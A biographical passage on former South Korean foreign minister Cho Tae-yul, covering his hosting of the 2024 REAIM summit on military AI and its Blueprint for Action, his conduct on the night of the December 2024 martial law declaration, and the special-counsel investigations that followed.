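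The foreign and defence ministries organised the Seoul summit on 9 and 10 September, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts. It drew 1,952 people from 96 countries, including 38 ministerial-level officials, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Cho gave the opening and closing speeches. On the second day he chaired a roundtable where representatives of more than 90 states set out national positions, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, who later helped President Yoon impose martial law, gave the roundtable's keynote speech.

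Cho built his *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024) around "three A's": assessment, application and anchoring governance. He used "assessment" to mean a balanced understanding of how AI affects peace and security, as a basis for "minimum guardrails". For example, he said AI must not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction or threaten human civilisation.

Cho wanted governments to decide what "responsible" use of military AI requires in practice. He wanted them to discuss safeguards against misuse and legal reviews to check that military AI complies with international law. He also wanted mechanisms to stop autonomous weapons from making life-and-death decisions "without appropriate human oversight".

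The third A, anchoring governance, concerned the framework that would hold these guardrails and measures in place. Cho said it had to be "agile" because the technology was advancing quickly, and that states could not build it alone. In his view, REAIM's strength was that it also included companies, academics and civil society.

Cho's three A's were more an outline of the summit he was hosting than a theory of his own. The three plenary sessions covered the same subjects in the same order, as do the three parts of the resulting document.

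In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), Cho listed the risks of military AI as unintended escalation during a conflict, failures caused by bias, and "potentially devastating misalignment with human intent". He listed the benefits as greater precision, less harm to civilians and more efficient peacekeeping. He said that human choices, not the technology, would decide the outcome.

Cho's tone varied with the occasion. In the opening speech, he quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that creating AI might be the last event in human history. That evening, in a toast published as *Welcome Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), he said AI's effect on warfare could be "devastating if unchecked" but called the challenge "rather familiar", since people had put almost every invention to military use. The toast seems closer to the view he acted on, because everything he proposed in Seoul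 was ordinary diplomacy.

### The Blueprint for Action

The summit's outcome document, REAIM's *Blueprint for Action* (2024), has 20 points and is not legally binding. Its endorsers agreed that international law applies to military AI, that humans remain accountable for its use and can never transfer this responsibility to machines, and that the personnel concerned should be able to understand and trace what a system produces. They committed to further talks on measures such as testing, training and national oversight, and encouraged legal reviews and the sharing of good practice. Several points concern helping developing countries take part in the discussions.

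Besides weapons that choose their own targets, the document covers many other military uses of AI, notably systems that advise commanders in combat and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about the use of nuclear weapons.

The wording on other weapons is looser. The endorsers accepted that "appropriate human involvement" must continue, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, but did not define "appropriate". A military could claim to meet that standard by having an officer approve every strike or by only setting limits in advance. The Blueprint does not ban any weapon or set up a body to check compliance. Just Security, an American online journal, called it an important step in raising awareness but "light on how to operationalize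 the various actions".

Sixty-one countries endorsed the text, including the United States, Japan, France, Britain, Pakistan and Ukraine. About thirty other countries attended but did not endorse it, including China, India and Israel, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

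China's refusal was the main disappointment, because it had endorsed the first summit's Call to Action and sent a delegation to Cho's roundtable. The Asia Pacific Foundation suggests that China wanted a free hand to compete with the United States and preferred to work through the UN. According to Just Security, China objected mainly to the wording on human involvement in nuclear decisions. This explanation fits the timing better. China had endorsed the earlier text despite its rivalry with the United States, and the nuclear wording was among the details added since The Hague, according to a Reuters report in China Daily, *South Korea summit drafts 'blueprint' for AI use in military* (2024).

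### Voluntary norms or a treaty

Cho called the Blueprint "our foundation" and said the work was "just the beginning". He argued for starting with voluntary norms because a flexible process could keep up with the technology and include the companies that build it. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research made the diplomatic argument for this approach more directly in Seoul, telling Reuters that many countries might refuse to take part if the process went "too fast, too soon".

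Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, had rejected this approach before the summit opened. Its *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) cited reports that Israel had used a system in Gaza that suggested people to strike, and that the United States had used AI to identify targets in Iraq and Syria. It argued that talks on "responsible" AI had little use unless governments were prepared to say whether such practices were acceptable. The Blueprint recognises decision-support systems as a matter for "particular policy attention" but does not say whether any actual use of them is acceptable.

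The campaign also called REAIM an industry event that favoured companies with an interest in selling military AI. The South Korean foreign ministry's own account partly supports this, since the ministry reported that Korean companies used the summit's exhibition to "promote their products and technologies". The companies were in Seoul as sellers as well as experts, though there are good reasons to consult the people who build and test these systems.

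The campaigners' third objection was that REAIM distracted governments from negotiating binding law. They wanted the UN General Assembly to start treaty talks, because a small minority cannot block a decision there. Cho had cited the Geneva Conventions, then 75 years old, as an example of what countries could achieve together, and regretted that they came only after the world wars. His example helps the campaigners' case, because those conventions are binding treaties. In Seoul, however, he did not argue against a treaty on AI, and the Blueprint's endorsers said it should complement the existing UN talks on autonomous weapons.

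### Developments since the Seoul summit

The first results favoured Cho's approach. South Korea and the Netherlands took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a committee approved a resolution on military AI that autumn by 165 votes to 2, with six abstentions. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. China neither opposed it nor abstained, although it had refused to endorse the Blueprint two months earlier. On 24 December 2024, the full Assembly adopted the resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), its first on the subject, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

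A second resolution, in December 2025, led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. The talks could develop into a permanent forum, but *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, identifies the great powers' reluctance to make rules together and "the patchwork of existing initiatives" as obstacles. Cho had also used the word "patchwork" for the problem in May 2024.

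The REAIM summits lost support after Seoul. At the close of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its document, *Pathways to Action*, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The total later reached 45, according to the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, still well below Seoul's 61. South Korea endorsed the document, but the United States and China did not.

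The text was also weaker on nuclear weapons than the Blueprint. Cho had said he looked forward to the report of an expert commission set up after the first summit. That report recommended a legally binding agreement to keep decisions on nuclear use under human control. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, found that the governments in A Coruña left out this recommendation and two of the commission's four other main ones. The A Coruña summit ended with no indication that there would be a fourth summit.

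Cho had left office by then, and some of the causes had little to do with his approach. The organisers had planned the meeting for late 2025, and it lost momentum when it was delayed. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that delegates told Reuters tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Even so, the lower count weakens the argument that voluntary norms should come first because they are easier to accept. The United States had endorsed two such texts and then declined a third that was also not legally binding.

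The campaign for a treaty also made little progress. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 its 128 members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

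On 21 November the members agreed to spend two years drawing up an "instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had rejected the word "negotiate", so they agreed to "elaborate" it instead. The conference's president said the work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

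Many more countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons than had endorsed the Blueprint, which weakens Persi Paoli's warning about moving too fast. But the decision also shows why Cho's government began with something softer, because the countries whose restraint would matter most resisted a treaty. The campaigners' remaining option is to leave the consensus forum, as the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). The willing majority could then write a treaty, but it would not bind the holdouts. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, had raised this problem in Seoul, saying that the "whole world" would never be on board and asking what to do about those who did not comply.

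## Martial law, departure from office and the investigations

President Yoon declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, accusing opposition forces of "anti-state activities", and the National Assembly overturned it within hours. Before the announcement, Yoon called Cho and other ministers to his office. Cho later described the evening to parliament and to investigators. Testimony from other ministers and security camera footage of the room where they gathered support parts of his account.

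### Cho's objections

Cho did not know why Yoon had sent for him. He assumed the meeting was about contact with Donald Trump, who had won the American election a month earlier, according to Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2025). When he learned of the plan, he asked Yoon several times to reconsider. He told parliament on 13 December that he had warned of the damage to foreign policy and said the decision could undo everything the country had achieved in 70 years. Yoon answered that the matter was urgent and that he could not take it back, according to The Korea Times' *FM Cho says martial law chaos caused 'serious damage' to Korea's diplomacy*.

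Choi Sang-mok, the finance minister, described a very similar exchange. He testified that he told Yoon the country's credibility abroad would plummet and the economy would collapse, and that Yoon replied that everything was ready and there was "no turning back" (Financial News' *Choi Sang-mok* (2025)).

The strongest support for Cho comes from the trial of the prime minister, Han Duck-soo. In January 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Han to 23 years in prison for his part in what it ruled was an insurrection. Han claimed that he had opposed martial law, but the judges did not take his word for it and went through the camera footage minute by minute. They found that at about 10.04 p.m. Choi and Cho were trying to persuade Yoon while Han stayed silent, according to Financial News' *He nodded as Yoon went to declare martial law* (2026). The court was judging Han's conduct, not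 Cho's. Financial News' *'Martial Law Confusion' Han Duck-soo Admits* (2025) reported that Han had testified that he thought it better for experienced figures such as Choi and Cho to speak up.

Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister, said that some ministers had agreed with martial law, but would not name them. Han contradicted him at the Constitutional Court in February 2025, saying that everyone had been worried and had tried to stop it (The Asia Business Daily's *At the Impeachment Witness Stand, Former South Korean Official Says "All Opposed"*). Han's testimony is weak evidence, because he later admitted lying to the same court about documents from that night. But nothing connects Cho with the unnamed supporters, and the footage suggests he was not one of them.

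### Staying in the room

It is harder to judge whether Cho should have stayed. The formal meeting began at 10.16 p.m. and ended two minutes later, when Yoon left to make the announcement. Prosecutors said it was held to reach the quorum required to declare martial law, and that some ministers came without knowing the plan (Financial News' *Participants of the '5-Minute Martial Law Meeting' to Face Each Other* (2025)). Song Mi-ryeong, the agriculture minister, testified that it was an announcement, not a Cabinet meeting. She said in tears that she had been there to make up the numbers, and that martial law might not have happened if the ministers had stayed away (Financial News' *Song Mi-ryeong* (2025)).

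Her regret applies to Cho too. The Cabinet had 21 members and needed 11 for a quorum. The Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor Summons Former Foreign Minister Cho Taeil* counts 11 people at the meeting, while Financial News counts 12 officials in the room, so one or two departures might have left it without a quorum. Yoon might have gone ahead anyway. Kim told the Constitutional Court that deliberations had taken place earlier that evening without a quorum, and Yoon had already told both Cho and Choi that he would not turn back. Cho had perhaps an hour to think of walking out in protest, and he spent at least some of it arguing with the president.

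By his own account, Cho also refused to sign a related document that a member of the president's staff later brought him. Song's testimony makes this believable. She recalled that either Han or the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, said signatures would prove only attendance, not consent. Choi replied that he would do his work but could not sign, and Song told Han that she would find it difficult to sign too, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Song Miryung Says "Yoon Called Martial Law 'Nothing Special' After Declaration"*.

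### The sheet of instructions

During the evening Cho received a sheet of paper that briefly set out what the foreign minister was to do under martial law. Cho and Kim Yong-hyun both say it existed, but they differ on how Cho received it and apparently on what instructions it contained. Cho did not keep it.

Cho says that Yoon handed him the sheet directly and that he remembers only a few words of it, including "diplomatic offices abroad". Kim told the Constitutional Court in January 2025 that he had written it, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-defense minister claims responsibility for martial law, shields embattled president*. Yoon could then have given it to Cho, but in The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun "Some Cabinet members agreed on emergency martial law"*, Kim claims to have delivered it as well. Cho is the more credible witness on that point, because it made little difference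 to his own position which of the two men gave him the paper, whereas Kim was taking the blame for much of the plan while Yoon sat in the courtroom.

Kim said the sheet instructed Cho to ask foreign envoys in Korea to support martial law. The words Cho remembers suggest instructions for South Korea's own embassies, and Lokmat Times likewise says the sheet contained instructions on how diplomatic missions should operate. The sheet could have contained both sets of instructions. Kim's version is more damaging to Cho because it would have made him responsible for defending martial law to other governments. There is no sign that he approached any foreign envoy for that purpose that night, and he avoided the most important one.

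Cho's poor memory of the sheet still invites doubt, because a diplomat with four decades of experience might be expected to remember a president's written orders from the night martial law was declared. Camera footage also shows Han holding two documents and reading them with Cho and the unification minister, Kim Young-ho, according to The Asia Business Daily's *CCTV Footage from Day of Martial Law Released*. The footage does not establish that either document was Cho's sheet.

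Choi's case shows that such a lapse is possible, though it does not prove that Cho's was genuine. Choi remembered receiving papers but called his memory "fragmented and incomplete", even though his sheet contained instructions to cut off the National Assembly's funds and find money for an emergency legislature. Investigators had Choi's sheet, so judges and lawyers could question him about the wording, which they could not do with Cho.

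### The ambassador's calls and the press guidance

Philip Goldberg, the American ambassador, called Cho during the night, but Cho did not take the calls. When lawmakers asked why, he said he had not wanted to "mislead" an ally about the situation and had thought it more important to consider what to tell Washington.

Cho's explanation made some sense. He opposed the declaration but was still Yoon's minister, so he could have told Goldberg that he disagreed with his own president or defended a decision he thought disastrous. He could also have said that he did not yet know what would happen. The United States had troops in South Korea and needed to know who was giving orders to the South Korean army. His explanation would justify a short delay better than a night of silence, particularly from a minister who based his policy on the American alliance.

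Cho also considered resigning. He told parliament that he had been in "deep anguish" throughout martial law, torn between a personal conviction that he should go and a sense of duty to carry on. His case for staying was stronger after martial law ended, when the country needed someone to deal with worried allies, than during the night itself, when remaining in office meant serving a president who was using soldiers against parliament.

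On 5 December, after martial law had ended, the foreign ministry's spokesperson distributed guidance to foreign media that defended the declaration. Cho's explanation for avoiding Goldberg was that he feared misleading the Americans, yet within two days his ministry was giving journalists Yoon's justification. Investigators later wanted to question Cho about the guidance. It is unclear whether he approved it or saw it before it went out. If he did not, he had lost control of what his ministry was telling foreign media during a crisis.

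### Minister under the acting presidents

On 13 December Cho told parliament that martial law had done "serious damage" to South Korean diplomacy, and that recovery depended on restoring constitutional order through democratic procedures. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and a delegation led by Sweden's prime minister had cancelled trips to Seoul. On 14 December the National Assembly impeached Yoon, suspending him from office, and Han became acting president.

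Cho first met foreign journalists as minister on 18 December, at a joint press conference with the finance ministry. In his statement, published as *Opening Remarks* (Cho, 2024), he said he had been "personally stunned" by the declaration and had never imagined seeing martial law again. South Korea had last been under it in 1979, the year he joined the foreign service. He did not mention Yoon by name or refer to the guidance his ministry had given foreign media thirteen days earlier.

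He argued mainly that the crisis had shown the strength of South Korean democracy. He said the declaration had alarmed other countries, but the constitutional process had worked and order had held. He quoted Alexis de Tocqueville on democracy's capacity to correct itself. As evidence that allies agreed, he cited Han's call with President Joe Biden, his own with the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and supportive statements from the US Congress. However, Biden and Blinken had only a month left in office, so their confidence was little indication of the next US administration's view.

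Cho also made some practical commitments:

- The government would prepare plans on North Korea's nuclear weapons before Trump took office, in case he opened talks with Pyongyang.
- Ministers would draw on companies' help in approaching the new administration.
- Preparations would continue for the Asia-Pacific summit that South Korea was to host in Gyeongju in 2025, and for the sixtieth anniversary of relations with Japan.

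Foreign policy would otherwise stay as it was. Cho rejected the idea that it should now overlook the democratic values Koreans had just defended at home, and he repeated this to retired diplomats in January 2025. The conference could reassure investors and embassies that somebody was in charge, but a caretaker government could promise little beyond continuity. Parliament impeached Han too on 27 December, and Choi took over as acting president. Han returned in March. He and Choi resigned in May, and the education minister, Lee Ju-ho, ran the government until the election. Cho remained foreign minister throughout.

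The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, and Lee Jae Myung won the presidential election on 3 June. Cho stayed on as foreign minister under Lee until 18 July. His successor, Cho Hyun, was preparing to leave in November 2026, according to Prokerala's *South Korean FM Cho calls for bipartisan support for foreign policy*. Cho Tae-yul is not known to have taken another public post.

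### Questioning over martial law

The day after he left office, Cho Tae-yul was questioned by the team of Cho Eun-suk, the special counsel (an independent prosecutor empowered by a special law) investigating martial law. The team questioned him as a witness, not a suspect, about the meeting on 3 December, and also planned to ask about the press guidance. Three days earlier, it had searched the home of Cho Tae-yong, the former intelligence chief, on suspicion that he had helped delete records from secure telephones, but that search was unrelated to Cho Tae-yul.

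Cho is not known to have been charged. Of the others who were in the president's office that night, Yoon was sentenced to life in prison, Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years and Park Sung-jae, the justice minister, to 25 years, as JURIST's *Former South Korea justice minister sentenced to 25 years imprisonment* reported in July 2026. The contrast supports the view that prosecutors saw Cho as someone who had witnessed the plan and objected to it, but it does not show what they concluded about the press guidance.

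A further special counsel, whose team began work in February 2026, examined what South Korea had told other governments about martial law. In June, investigators questioned Yoon over allegations that he had directed the foreign ministry and the presidential National Security Office to send allies messages portraying martial law as legitimate. The messages described it as necessary to protect democracy and counter pro-North Korean forces, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon questioned over messages to justify failed imposition of martial law*. Herald Business reported that the team suspected the national security adviser, Shin Won-sik, and his deputy, Kim Tae-hyo, of instructing officials in both institutions to send them. On 29 July, prosecutors indicted Kim Tae-hyo, who was in custody, over messages intended for countries including the United States, Japan and Britain (Seoul Shinmun's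 *종합특검, 계엄 정당화 메시지 의혹 김태효 전 1차장 구속기소* (2026)).

These allegations make the missing sheet more important. If Kim Yong-hyun described it correctly, seeking foreign support was part of the plan before Yoon announced martial law, and Cho had received written orders to help. But if the security advisers gave orders directly to ministry officials, they may have bypassed a minister who had objected. It is unclear whether Cho knew about the messages.

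### The Lee Jong-sup affair

The second investigation treated Cho as a suspect. It began with the death of Chae Su-geun, a young marine swept away by a swollen stream in July 2023 while searching for flood victims. Investigators suspected that Yoon's government had interfered in the military inquiry to protect people responsible for the search. Lee Jong-sup, defence minister at the time, was one of the main suspects. The state anti-corruption agency had obtained a travel ban on him, but in March 2024, while Cho was foreign minister, the government appointed Lee ambassador to Australia. The justice ministry lifted the ban four days later and Lee left the country. He returned after 11 days because of the public outcry.

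Another special counsel, Lee Myeong-hyeon, suspected that the posting was meant to help Lee Jong-sup escape. On 4 August 2025 his team seized Cho's mobile phone and car. Cho was a suspect on possible charges of aiding an escape and abuse of authority, as Financial News' *Special Prosecutor Cha Sang-byeong to summon former Minister Jo Tae-yeol soon* (2025) reported. The foreign ministry had handled the practical side of the appointment, from the review of Lee Jong-sup's qualifications to his departure, return and resignation. Investigators wanted to know how he had passed that review and received a diplomatic passport when he could not legally leave the country.

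Cho appeared for questioning as a suspect on 24 September and told reporters, "I will speak sincerely during the investigation" (The Korea Times, *Ex-foreign minister appears for special counsel questioning*). He is not known to have commented further in public on the case, so his defence has to be inferred from the evidence.

According to the special counsel, Yoon ordered the appointment in November 2023. In December Cho Tae-yong, then national security adviser, told Jang Ho-jin, the First Vice Minister of Foreign Affairs, to start the process so that Lee could go by January. Cho Tae-yul became minister only in January 2024, after those orders, which counts in his favor. But the procedures he might have stopped took place after he took office, and the dates do not show whether he knew about the travel ban when they went ahead.

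On 27 November 2025 the special counsel indicted Yoon, Cho Tae-yong, Jang, Park Sung-jae, former vice justice minister Shim Woo-jung and presidential secretary Lee Si-won. Cho Tae-yul was not among the six. The Asia Business Daily's *Marine Special Prosecutor Indicts Six Including Yoon* sets out the charges. The team also said it had suspended the indictment of an immigration official who had cooperated fully, but no similar announcement about Cho Tae-yul is known. He may have received a formal decision not to prosecute, but his absence from the indictment does not prove this, nor does it amount to a finding that he did nothing wrong.

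At the end of the trial in July 2026, prosecutors asked for five years in prison for Yoon, three each for Cho Tae-yong and Park, and two each for the others (NewsTomato, *특검, '이종섭 호주대사 도피' 의혹 윤석열에 징역5년 구형*, 2026). On 11 September the Seoul Central District Court acquitted all six.

The judges' reasons, reported in *"尹 '런종섭' 무죄"...법원 "도피의사 없었다"* (최, 2026), bear directly on the suspicion against Cho. They found it hard to conclude that Yoon had meant to help Lee escape. When Yoon chose Lee in September 2023, the anti-corruption agency had received a complaint but gone no further, and Yoon learned of the travel ban only about six months after discussions of the appointment began. The court accepted that he might have chosen a former defence minister because Australia was an important defence partner. It also held that the posting was not legally an escape, because an ambassador could return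 temporarily to answer a summons. The abuse of power charges failed for lack of evidence (Seoul Shinmun, *尹, ‘이종섭 호주 도피’ 혐의 1심 무죄…“도피 의사 있었다 보기 어려워”*, 2026).

A higher court could disagree with this first-instance ruling. While it stands, it would be difficult to convict Cho of aiding an escape, because the court found that no escape took place. The ruling does not settle whether his ministry reviewed Lee's appointment properly.
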